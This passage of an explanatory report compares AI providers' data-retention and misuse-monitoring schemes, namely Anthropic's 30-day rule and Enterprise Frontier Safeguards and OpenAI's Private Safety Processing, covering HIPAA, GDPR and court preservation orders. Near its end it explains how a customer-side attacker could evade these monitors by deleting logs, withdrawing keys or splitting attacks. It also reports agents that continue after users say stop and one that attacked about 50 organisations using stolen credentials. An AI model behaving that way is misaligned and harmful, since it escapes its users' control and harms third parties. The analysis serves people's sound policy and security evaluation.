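| Claude Code with ZDR | Yes | No |
| Claude Code or Cowork, run locally on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan with an added HIPAA configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code or Cowork with standard retention, without that configuration | No | Yes |

Fable 5 works in setups that Anthropic's BAA does not cover, which makes those setups dangerous. Suppose a hospital's programmers use the API with ZDR and get an error when they try Fable 5. An administrator gets rid of the error by turning on retention in a new workspace, but the BAA does not cover that workspace. If a programmer then sends it a patient's record, the hospital has probably broken HIPAA. If a software company made the same change, the only result would be that Anthropic kept a copy of what it sent.

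The safe route is a separate HIPAA-ready API organisation, where Anthropic applies standard retention under the BAA. A single organisation can't have both HIPAA readiness and ZDR, and the BAA doesn't cover Claude Code in a HIPAA-ready API organisation. A hospital that wants Fable 5 in its own software and ZDR for its programmers therefore needs two organisations, and has to make sure that staff send patient records only to services the BAA covers. Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* warns that some features of the HIPAA-ready chat plan remain available even though the BAA doesn't cover them.

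According to Aptible, which sells hosting for health-care software, BAAs signed before December 2, 2025 covered only the API, and only with ZDR. BAAs signed from April 1, 2026 offered an option without ZDR. Fable 5 didn't allow ZDR, so on June 9 a hospital with an old BAA would have had to sign a newer one before sending the model any patient records.

*Is Claude HIPAA Compliant*, a page by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, quotes an earlier Anthropic statement that no setup allowed Covered Models in Claude Code or Cowork under the BAA, so even programmers whose organisations had signed the newest version could not use them there. Anthropic later allowed such use by adding the HIPAA configuration. It can also expressly authorise an organisation to use Covered Models with ZDR, which is how its temporary exemption works.

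Anthropic's business associate agreement (BAA) does not cover Claude bought through a cloud provider, so hospitals that buy it this way rely on the provider's BAA. Until September, Amazon's terms allowed it to pass Fable prompts to Anthropic, so a hospital that had a BAA with Amazon but not with Anthropic could hardly have used Fable 5 for patient records.

### Personal data in Europe

Willing claimed that storing proprietary data violates the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. As worded, this is wrong, because the GDPR protects information about identifiable people, not trade secrets. A chip design or a pricing formula may contain no personal data. Many business prompts do contain some, however, such as a customer's complaint or the names in an email thread.

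Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep personal data in prompts only as long as it needs to for a stated purpose, but there is no fixed number of days. Keeping prompts for 30 days to detect attacks is not obviously excessive, and Anthropic already kept business customers' API prompts for up to that long under its default terms. If the GDPR banned such storage outright, those customers would have been in breach well before Fable 5.

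Anthropic would still have to show that it needs the data for 30 days, and it has published no test of shorter periods. EFS lets customers hold the text themselves, which may make Anthropic's position harder to defend.

A more serious legal question is whether the storage serves the customer's purposes or Anthropic's. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. A bank that uses Claude to answer complaints is the controller, and its contract must set out what Anthropic may do as processor, for how long and under what security. But Anthropic decided to keep the text for 30 days and search it for misuse. The GDPR treats a processor that makes such decisions itself as a controller for that use of the data.

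Anthropic could answer that customers who turn on retention are instructing it to store the text. Amazon's summer terms treated customers' consent the same way. A sceptical regulator might reply that customers had no influence over the purpose of the retention and could only accept or refuse it.

If Anthropic is a controller, its customer needs a legal ground for giving it the data. For ordinary personal data, the customer could plausibly rely on a "legitimate interest" in preventing serious misuse. For health records and other especially sensitive data, the GDPR also requires a specific exception. A European clinic that sent patient notes to Fable 5 without such an exception could well be breaking the law. This is the best argument for Willing's claim, but it applies only to especially sensitive data.

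Most of the other obligations make adoption slow or expensive without forbidding it. A company may have to update its records and privacy notices, assess the risks to the people whose data is involved, and make sure it can handle their requests to access or delete that data. It also needs a recognised legal basis for sending the data to the United States, although it would usually have needed one under zero data retention (ZDR) too.

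Adding a sub-processor can take weeks. Suppose a German company sells payroll software to 500 employers and runs it on Claude through Bedrock. Amazon is its approved sub-processor, and the company has agreed in its contracts to give employers 30 days' notice of any new one. This notice period is common, but the GDPR does not set it. To use Fable 5 under the summer terms, the company would have had to add Anthropic. If it had sent the notice on launch day, it could not have started using the model until July 9, and any employer that objected could have delayed it further. A company that already bought Claude directly had Anthropic on its list of sub-processors, but might still have promised its customers that nobody stored their data.

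Willing could accurately have written that the GDPR made it hard for many European companies to use Fable 5 with personal data, and risky for some to use it with health data. A company that completes the required paperwork can lawfully use the model, though a compliance team under pressure may see little difference between an illegal product and one that needs three months of paperwork.

### The 2025 order against OpenAI

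Even a company whose paperwork is in order cannot be certain that Anthropic will delete its text on day 30. The 30-day limit does not apply to flagged text or to anything the law requires Anthropic to keep. In a US lawsuit, each side must preserve evidence that may be relevant, and a court can order either side to stop deleting records. When someone sues an AI company, this evidence can include the prompts of customers who are not involved in the case.

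On May 13, 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted". The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Willison noted that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

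OpenAI objected that many people delete chats for privacy reasons. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. He found it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete their data because they were using the model to infringe copyright.

OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), since the company had no stored text of theirs to keep. Its Enterprise and Edu chat plans were also unaffected. For businesses on the default API terms, the order replaced a 30-day retention limit with indefinite retention. Fable 5's customers accepted the risk of a similar order when they gave up ZDR a year later.

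Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes how an agreement in October 2025 ended OpenAI's open-ended duty to preserve text, limiting preservation to particular groups of users and excluding some regions. By then, OpenAI had spent months keeping text it would normally have deleted.

OpenAI also had to give some of the stored data to the opposing party. According to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, the court refused in December 2025 to reconsider an order that OpenAI produce 20 million logs of prompts and outputs, most of which OpenAI had argued were irrelevant. Identifying details were to be removed from the logs, but this doesn't necessarily protect secrets, because a description of an unannounced product may be recognisable without anyone's name on it.

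ZDR is good protection against this kind of order, but not a guarantee. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to preserve log data that existed only briefly in its servers' working memory. An AI company would have a strong argument that recording every ZDR prompt was out of proportion to a copyright dispute, but a judge could still reject it.

### The July 2026 order against Anthropic

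Music publishers first sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) how the publishers would get a sample of 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs. But a judge refused to give them the names of people who had used Claude to get lyrics, according to Eslinger (2025) in *Music Publishers Denied Anthropic User Info In AI Case*.

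The preservation order came in late July 2026, four weeks after Fable 5 returned to the market. Mealey's' *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to keep three sets of records:

- 250 million prompts and outputs chosen at random from before January 28, 2026
- another 250 million chosen at random from between January 28 and March 24
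- any records from the period containing certain terms relevant to the lyrics dispute.

January 28 was probably chosen because the publishers filed a second lawsuit that day, adding a claim that Anthropic had downloaded pirated lyrics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026).

The sample can't contain any Fable 5 prompts, because it stops on March 24 and Anthropic released the model on June 9. A customer who feared for its Fable data after reading the headline in July was therefore reacting to a sample of older prompts.

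It is less clear whether the sample contains business data. Mealey's does not state whether business customers were included or excluded. Anthropic would ordinarily have deleted default API prompts from March 24 by late April, three months before the order. They could be in the sample only if Anthropic had already stopped deleting them, perhaps because of the January lawsuit, or had kept them for some other reason. Saved conversations from business chat plans are more likely to be there, since Anthropic keeps those until the user deletes them. Anthropic should have had almost nothing from ZDR customers apart from flagged text.

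The order was milder for businesses than the one against OpenAI because it covered a sample from a fixed period in the past, whereas OpenAI had to keep nearly everything from the date of its order onwards. But if a court issued Anthropic an order like the one against OpenAI, it would cover every Fable prompt still in storage and every one sent afterwards.

In November, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic probably still has to keep the records because the dispute isn't over.

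### A contract draft sent to Fable 5

Suppose a law firm buys Claude directly from Anthropic and has ZDR in every workspace except one it opened for Fable 5. On day 0, a lawyer uploads the text of a draft contract for the sale of a vaccine company, including the buyer's name and the price, and asks Fable 5 to find weaknesses. The table shows what happens to Anthropic's copy of the draft and of Fable's comments if nothing unusual occurs, if a classifier flags the request on day 12 because the draft lists dangerous viruses, or if a court orders Anthropic on day 12 to stop deleting prompts.

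| | Nothing unusual | Flag on day 12 | Court order on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Anthropic holds a copy that its staff can't read by default | The same | The same |
| Day 30 | Deletion is due | A reviewer may have read the copy, and Anthropic may exempt it from deletion | Anthropic has to keep the copy |
| Day 31 | The copy is gone | The copy may still exist, possibly for up to two years | The copy exists until the court allows deletion |

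The two-year limit comes from CX Today and is unconfirmed. In every case the firm still has its own draft and whatever it saved of Fable's answer. If the lawyer had used Opus in one of the firm's ZDR workspaces, Anthropic would have had no copy even on day 1, unless a classifier had flagged the request.

A court order that arrived on day 40 would be too late to preserve the unflagged copy. An order like the one in July would cover the draft only if the draft fell within the chosen dates and either appeared in the random sample or contained one of the search terms.

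If the lawyer returns to the same conversation on day 20, the software will usually send the draft to Anthropic again, and that copy is presumably not due for deletion until day 50. The firm can't promise its client a deletion date, but it can say that Anthropic should delete the draft about 30 days after the last message in the conversation, unless a classifier flags it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

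## OpenAI's competing offer: Private Safety Processing

If the law firm had sent its draft to an OpenAI model under zero data retention (ZDR), it could have told its client that OpenAI would ordinarily keep no copy. On August 19, 2026, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. The announcement also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for detecting misuse spread across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

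Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI wrote that some recent deployments of frontier models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations. Anthropic had already written in a risk report the week before, quoted by Axios, that its retention rule posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

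OpenAI saw the same danger as Anthropic and also concluded that a safety system has to compare requests over time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. OpenAI was also worried about agents that carry on after a user tells them to stop. However, it did not accept that the AI company has to hold readable text to compare requests.

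### From a request to an alert

On its default business terms, OpenAI keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, much as Anthropic does. Under ZDR it keeps neither, and its classifiers judge each exchange separately. PSP adds a store of selected past exchanges, which the customer provides. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a September article by an AI consultancy, summarises OpenAI's setup guide. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives roughly this sequence:

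1. The customer's software sends a prompt, and the model answers as usual.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for closer attention, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and output.
3. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage on Amazon's S3 or Microsoft's Azure, where it expires after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
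4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and look for a pattern of misuse.
5. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to show them to OpenAI in order to appeal or explain.

Because of the sampling in step 2, a customer will still accumulate some records even if its staff never trigger a classifier. OpenAI may want ordinary traffic to compare with suspicious requests, and a random sample may also catch some of what the classifiers miss.

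The customer must set up the storage, give OpenAI's systems access to it, and keep its own clean-up rules from deleting the records early. A firm that normally erases all logs after a week would have to make an exception for these. OpenAI mentions further technical and operational requirements in the November 2026 version of its developer documentation. A large bank could handle this easily, but a 20-person startup might find it a nuisance.

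### Who holds the keys

Convective reports that when customer-managed keys are on, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. That wording suggests the feature has to be switched on. A company that leaves it off may be relying more on OpenAI's access rules than on encryption.

As with Anthropic's customer-managed keys, the key has to stay active while the monitoring runs. In OpenAI's existing product for customer-held keys, the customer keeps the master key and lets OpenAI's systems use the customer's key service to decrypt data. OpenAI renews its decryption keys every hour, so withdrawing permission would presumably end OpenAI's access within about an hour. The details of PSP may differ.

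Under PSP, OpenAI's automated systems can read some prompts again after the model has answered them, so the company promises only that its personnel won't see the text.

### What OpenAI loses by not reading

In the hypothetical payments company example, a thief used the company's stolen credential for nine days. If PSP detected the thief's activity, OpenAI might learn that the account showed signs of preparing a cyberattack and that the severity was high. OpenAI's investigators could not read the requests to find out what the thief was doing, but the payments company could.

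This works well when someone has stolen an honest customer's password, but badly when the customer is the attacker, because OpenAI would have to rely on the alert alone or ask the suspect for the evidence. Such cases should be rare under ZDR, since OpenAI approves each customer first. But a dishonest employee at an approved company might also control the records. OpenAI could also suspend an innocent company over an alert that OpenAI's staff cannot check.

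PSP also keeps less text than Anthropic's June rule, which covered everything sent to Fable 5. Suppose OpenAI's classifiers refer any exchange that scores above 0.3 and its sampling policy selects 1% of the rest, though the real settings may be quite different. The payments company and the thief together sent 3,708 requests in nine days, of which 126 scored above 0.3. PSP would store those and about 36 others, or 4% of the total. These would include about half of the thief's requests, probably enough to show what the thief was doing.

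But if the thief used a new technique that the classifiers did not recognise, PSP would store only about one of the thief's 108 requests, leaving OpenAI little to recheck once it learned of the technique. Anthropic's full month of stored text has its clearest technical advantage over PSP in this case.

### Exceptions to ZDR

According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the company keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person reviews them. It does this because US law requires AI companies to report apparent material of this kind. The exception applies under ZDR with or without PSP. If a children's hospital sends clinical photographs and OpenAI's systems flag one by mistake, an OpenAI employee could see a patient's picture.

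According to OpenAI's November documentation, ZDR also excludes batch processing, stored files, fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's examples) and the agents interface. These products may store the data they need to work, in several cases until the customer deletes it. Excluding the agents interface is a little awkward because OpenAI justified PSP partly by the risks of agents. Developers can still build agents on the eligible interfaces, but they have to store the agents' working data themselves.

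Some eligible features keep data briefly. When a developer asks for a long answer in the background, OpenAI stores the answer for about ten minutes so the developer's software can collect it. OpenAI may also keep encrypted results of earlier computation for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work on the same long prompt.

### OpenAI's right to withdraw ZDR

OpenAI's promise to keep offering ZDR is weaker than the title of its announcement suggests. In June 2026, the month Anthropic introduced its rule, OpenAI had already reserved the right on its developer pages to make GPT-5.5 and later models ineligible for ZDR. The November version of those pages gives OpenAI two ways to withdraw ZDR from specific customers, and limits neither to particular model generations.

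Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI may declare a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a particular customer and store that customer's content, encrypted, on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. It excludes this content from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep content that classifiers flag as a possible violation and have its staff read it. OpenAI has the same rights with customers on Modified Abuse Monitoring, a lighter arrangement that keeps text out of the abuse logs but allows other features to store it.

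| Arrangement | What is kept for safety checks | Where | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default terms | Prompts and outputs, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's systems | Yes |
| ZDR | Nothing | Not applicable | No |
| ZDR with PSP | Flagged and sampled exchanges, for 30 days | The customer's storage | Only if the customer shares them |
| Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample of requests | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
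| Safety Retention | Content flagged by classifiers | OpenAI's systems | Yes |

The exception for suspected child abuse images applies to all five arrangements.

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It sets no such condition for Private Retention, the milder measure. It must notify the customer in writing before imposing either, but the developer documentation does not specify a minimum notice period. A hospital with OpenAI's health-care agreement could keep sending patient data under the new arrangement once OpenAI had set up the hospital's account for it.

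Private Retention looks like a development of an option that OpenAI described more attractively in August. OpenAI was then working on a way to store content on its own infrastructure under keys that the customer controlled, and it promised that its personnel would have no copy of the keys. This sounded like a convenience for customers who did not want to run their own storage. By November, OpenAI could require a customer's content to be stored on OpenAI's infrastructure. In describing Private Retention, OpenAI mentions encryption but not who holds the keys, and it refers readers to an appendix of its white paper for details.

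Who holds the keys matters because of the exception for legally required review. If only the customer could decrypt the records, a court that ordered OpenAI to hand them over would get unreadable files. If OpenAI can decrypt them, a customer under Private Retention faces much the same risk as OpenAI's ordinary business customers did under the 2025 preservation order.

No public report shows that OpenAI had used either right by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that it hadn't, because OpenAI notifies the affected customer privately, and the customer has little reason to announce that OpenAI considers it a special case. IntuitionLabs, which advises life-science companies, sensibly concludes that a provider can narrow ZDR after the customer has signed the contract.

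OpenAI's reserved rights are still milder than what Anthropic did in June. Anthropic ended ZDR on Fable 5 for every customer at once, whereas OpenAI would have to identify a specific customer and warn it first. But OpenAI also kept the right to change its terms, so a compliance officer who rejected Fable 5 over that risk would have a similar concern about OpenAI.

### Whether the name is accurate

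Under PSP, "zero data retention" is still a nearly accurate description of what OpenAI itself stores. OpenAI holds an index, a location and an alert, but no prompts or outputs except the flagged images. None of this would be much use to an intruder or a court.

Many customers probably take the phrase to mean that no copy exists anywhere, which is no longer true under PSP. Convective observes that the data is now kept in storage the customer owns, and that most compliance teams would not expect this from the name. It says this is not a criticism, since OpenAI published the terms.

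If somebody sues the customer, the records in the new copy may be evidence, and the customer may have to keep them beyond the usual 30 days. The records are also an unusually sensitive selection, since many were saved because a classifier flagged them as potentially dangerous. A drug company's collection might be mostly its researchers' questions about toxic compounds.

This matters less to customers who already keep their own records. Many businesses log their prompts to fix faults or satisfy auditors, so PSP mostly duplicates text they already have. But a law firm that has promised a client that no record of a conversation will survive can't keep that promise if PSP selects the conversation. "No retention by OpenAI" would be a better name, and a better way for the firm to describe it to clients.

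### Trusting software that nobody outside can inspect

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the two companies disagree about evidence. He says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert.

Gogia considers PSP feasible, because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but expects verification to be the hard part. The customer has to trust that OpenAI's software sends back only a category and a severity, and OpenAI has to trust that the customer will investigate alerts properly. Gogia also warns that PSP does not give a company a full forensic record, and that it shifts the work of investigating to the customer, which a hospital with two security staff may not welcome.

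OpenAI's engineers are aware of the verification problem. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali argues that better technology could strengthen both safety and privacy. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds such systems. One method, confidential computing, processes data in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't look into. Another, remote attestation, lets an outsider check cryptographically which software is running there. With both, a customer could verify some of OpenAI's claims itself. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. A customer that has checked one version of the monitoring software has to check again whenever OpenAI changes it.

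Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, is more optimistic about the commercial effect and told CBINEWS that designs like this could make it easier for banks and health-care companies to adopt AI, depending on the details and on what regulators advise. That seems right for companies that mainly objected to another firm holding their clients' text, but it is less clear for those that object to any automated monitoring, because PSP monitors them more closely than plain ZDR did.

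### How far PSP had got by December 2026

In August, OpenAI was testing PSP with a few early customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public. 金融界's *OpenAI将测试私人安全处理，预计9月推出* (2026), an AI-generated news brief, names Microsoft and the data company Databricks among the testers. If that is right, Microsoft was testing OpenAI's alternative about ten weeks after it reportedly kept Fable 5 from its own staff.

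OpenAI began a phased rollout of PSP to API customers on September 22, according to Convective. By late November its developer documentation described ZDR with PSP as an available arrangement, with a setup guide and a white paper. The documentation also still listed ZDR without PSP. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that every eligible customer could use PSP, or to have published any results, such as how many attacks it had caught or how many alerts were mistaken.

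Both remained limited to customers that OpenAI had approved, as The Stack's *OpenAI builds zero data retention system for frontier models* noted directly under its headline. Neither was available to people on ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans.

### Google's terms for Gemini

Google's Gemini models were the other obvious alternative. Under its 2025 terms for Vertex AI, then its cloud service for Gemini, Google stored prompts for abuse monitoring only if automated checks found something suspicious. It could keep those prompts for up to 30 days, and authorised staff could read them. Customers that paid by invoice, as large companies usually do, were exempt from this logging, and others could apply for an exemption.

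Google also held recent prompts and outputs in working memory for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, unless the customer turned this off. If a customer let Gemini consult Google Search, Google stored those prompts and outputs for 30 days, which the customer could avoid only by not using the feature. For developers who bought Gemini through the simpler Gemini API, Google kept prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect abuse.

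These terms predate the dispute, so a buyer in late 2026 would have had to confirm that they still applied to the newest Gemini model. As written, they gave a large bank something close to ZDR without requiring it to run its own storage.

In late August, a bank that wanted a leading model but could not let the vendor keep its text had at least two alternatives to Anthropic. It could ask OpenAI for ZDR and prepare for PSP, or use Gemini with search and caching turned off. It also had a reason to wait, because the day after OpenAI's announcement, news broke that Anthropic planned to let customers hold the retained data themselves.

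## Anthropic's revision: logs kept in the customer's own cloud

On August 20, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers store the retained prompts and outputs in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic confirmed the plan. Later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that the new system should help keep Salesforce customer data private while leaving Anthropic's safeguards in place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

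Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, the day it released Claude Fable 5.1. It promised to introduce EFS in phases from the autumn, and in the meantime gave eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

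### Who was still under the 30-day rule

In its November list of Covered Models, Anthropic still sets at least 30 days of retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model, on every platform. A business gets different terms only if Anthropic or its cloud provider accepts it as eligible. Willing wrote in a September headline that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement, but it had not done so for most customers.

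| Terms for using a Fable model, early December 2026 | Where the stored copy is | Who may read it after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Default | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Anthropic's reviewers, or Amazon's on Bedrock |
| Temporary ZDR | No copy, outside the exceptions | Nobody, outside the exceptions |
| EFS with all its options on | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff |

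The temporary ZDR covers only a customer's internal business applications. A bank could give Fable to its analysts under ZDR, but could not build it into an app for account holders on the same terms. Some companies that sell products built on Claude may pass ZDR on to their business customers if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, for example after misuse.

Anthropic says the arrangement is available for a limited time. Amazon and GitHub gave their customers a specific deadline, the end of 2026, 38 days after the beta opened. A large bank could easily take longer than that to approve a new storage system.

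According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the beta covered Anthropic's own Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, but not yet Microsoft Foundry, which was to follow soon.

### From a prompt to a Safety Case

Under EFS, a request to Fable goes through these steps:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt. Anthropic's classifiers check it as usual, and the model answers.
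2. The prompt and output go to storage that the customer controls, such as an account with Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps its own copy.
3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records, in which new requests replace the oldest ones. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen a credential.
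4. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or outputs. The customer can collect it from its storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts.
5. The customer's security team looks up the conversations in its own storage, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic runs the monitoring for customers who buy directly from it. On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and all the data stays in that provider's environment. Bedrock customers outside EFS still used Amazon's `aws_review` mode.

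The monitoring should catch people who spread an attack over many requests, and also agents that go further than their users intended. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. She also cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an agent attacked about 50 organisations by delegating tasks to other agents. It kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

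Anthropic does not give EFS a separate retention period. It states in its December documentation that Covered Models require 30 days of retention, while The Stack reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. This probably means that customers can keep the records for longer than 30 days but can't delete them sooner.

EFS appears to store every exchange with a Covered Model, so a full month of traffic can still be searched for newly discovered attacks. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing stores only a selection. Under the June rule, Anthropic could apparently use what customers sent to improve its classifiers, but it does not train models or classifiers on data stored under EFS.

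### The three options and what they cost

Customers choose which parts of EFS to turn on. They can store the data in their own cloud account, encrypt it with keys they manage, or have it reviewed only by automated systems, with no Anthropic employee looking at flagged text.

Anthropic had already offered customer-managed keys under the June rule, but they applied to text stored on Anthropic's own systems, and its reviewers could read that text after it was flagged.

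Anthropic's documentation treats "Anthropic Human Review off" as a separate setting, so a company that only moves its storage may not have ruled out review by Anthropic staff. A law firm that wants to promise clients that nobody at Anthropic will read their documents needs that setting as well as the storage.

Anthropic said in September that none of the options would change the model's behaviour, price or request limits. But some features stop working. Under EFS, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and does not run its hosted agent service. A customer that manages its own key also can't specify the format of a Covered Model's answers. An insurer that processes claims in overnight batches and relies on a fixed format to load the results into its database would have to rebuild its claims software before moving it to EFS.

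Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store, read and write the records, and to move data out of the provider's cloud (egress).

These bills should be small. Suppose a company sends Fable 5.1 a million requests a month, averaging 50,000 tokens each. At about four characters per token, that is 200 gigabytes of text, which costs about $5 a month to store at a typical price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte. If egress costs 9 cents per gigabyte and the monitoring system reads every record once a day for 30 days, that adds $540. The same requests would cost $500,000 at the base price of $10 per million input tokens given in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Even if discounts for repeated text cut that bill by 90%, storage and egress would add about 1%. Paying the people who investigate Safety Cases would cost far more.

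### What the banks and other customers asked for

Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important to the financial system. The banks worked partly through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the heads of information security at Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo.

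Eight ARC members helped define the conditions under which such a bank could run the most capable models. They wanted to decide who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated systems could see, and when a person could look at the data. The United States has eight globally important banks, so the eight members were probably those banks.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the arrangement is exactly what the bank asked for. He said the bank's logs stay in an environment it manages, under its own keys, while Anthropic operates the detection.

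Other companies had more ordinary reasons. Many told Anthropic that adding another vendor that holds sensitive data was a lot of work, much of which they could avoid by storing the logs with a cloud provider they already use. The payments company Stripe wanted its conversation logs in its own AWS environment, where its security rules would control who could read them. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, wanted flags to go straight to its security team.

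Few customers seem to have objected to monitoring itself. Large companies already watch their employees for theft and sabotage, and Anthropic reports that they wanted help doing the same for agents. They were less sure that Anthropic's automated systems would meet their regulators' standards.

Several customers sell AI products to other businesses and have made promises to them about their data. The data company Snowflake wanted to offer Anthropic's best models immediately without weakening its confidentiality guarantee. Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer, said that customer data and identities would never leave its own systems. For Cognition's customers, this is better than Anthropic keeping a copy, but Cognition may now hold records of their code that it would not otherwise have kept.

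Anthropic selected all these endorsements and published them on its own page. Some come from firms it labels "Service Partner", which presumably earn money from helping others adopt Claude. Many are in the future tense because the finished product was not yet available on September 1. The endorsements are decent evidence that the design resolved the banks' questions about custody, but not of how accurate the alerts are or how much work they create.

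### The stolen credential again

In the invented example of the payments company, a thief copied a credential and sent 12 extra requests a day for nine days, to prepare a break-in at another organisation. Suppose the company now uses EFS with all three options on.

Every request, including the thief's, is stored in the company's own cloud. By about the fourth day, the automated systems detect too many mildly suspicious requests and create a Safety Case. This tells the company's security team that something is wrong with the credential. The team opens the stored conversations and finds questions about a network that doesn't belong to the company. It asks the company's own testers whether they sent the requests. They didn't, so the team cancels the credential and reports the theft to Anthropic.

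This is probably faster than the same investigation would have been under the June rule, because the company can ask its testers directly, whereas an Anthropic reviewer would first have had to contact the company. But the organisation the thief planned to attack may be worse off. An Anthropic reviewer who read the text would have learned the organisation's name and could have warned it. Under EFS only the payments company knows the name, and its lawyers may hesitate to tell an outsider that someone used the company's account to plan an attack on it.

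The example also depends on the thief having only the credential. A thief who has broken into the payments company's cloud account may also be able to access the logs and the Safety Case, and a careful one would delete them. A copy at Anthropic would survive. The payments company can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate account that its ordinary administrators can't change.

If the security team ignores the Safety Case, the thief can carry on, at least until a single request is dangerous enough for the ordinary classifiers to block. Anthropic presumably knows the case exists, since its software created it and is meant to receive a report back. Neither the September announcement nor the November list of Covered Models sets a deadline for that report or a penalty for failing to send one. Anthropic could still suspend the account for breaking its usage policy, but it would have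 to decide without reading the conversations.

Like OpenAI's system, EFS is weakest when the customer itself is the attacker, because Anthropic has to rely on the suspect's own account. The attacker also learns from the Safety Case that the monitoring has detected something. An attacker who manages the encryption key can withdraw it, leaving the monitoring unable to read the data. Anthropic would surely notice that and could cut off access to Fable, but it would lose the evidence.

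Splitting an attack across several companies might also help an attacker. Under EFS, each company's text sits in separate storage, and Amazon or Google runs the monitoring for many of them. Anthropic says its safeguards still work across time and accounts, but it doesn't explain in the announcement whether they can connect two stolen credentials from different companies. They could probably do this using scores or short labels, without bringing the text together.

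### Objections to EFS

The most common complaint is that the data has merely "moved rooms", as The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) puts it. Popular AI had made the same point in August. Before June, a ZDR customer could use Anthropic's best model without anyone storing the conversation. Under EFS, the customer has to store it, and a court can order the customer to hand it over.

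Most of the companies that complained objected to where the logs were stored. A bank already keeps millions of sensitive records in its own cloud account and has staff, contracts and audits to protect them. If its prompts are logged there too, an intruder who breaks into Anthropic can't steal them from Anthropic's systems, and a court order that makes Anthropic preserve its own logs should not cover them. The customer can also withdraw the key, so the argument that Anthropic controls the records because its systems can read them looks weak. The complaint about retention is strongest for a law firm that promised a client that no record would exist.

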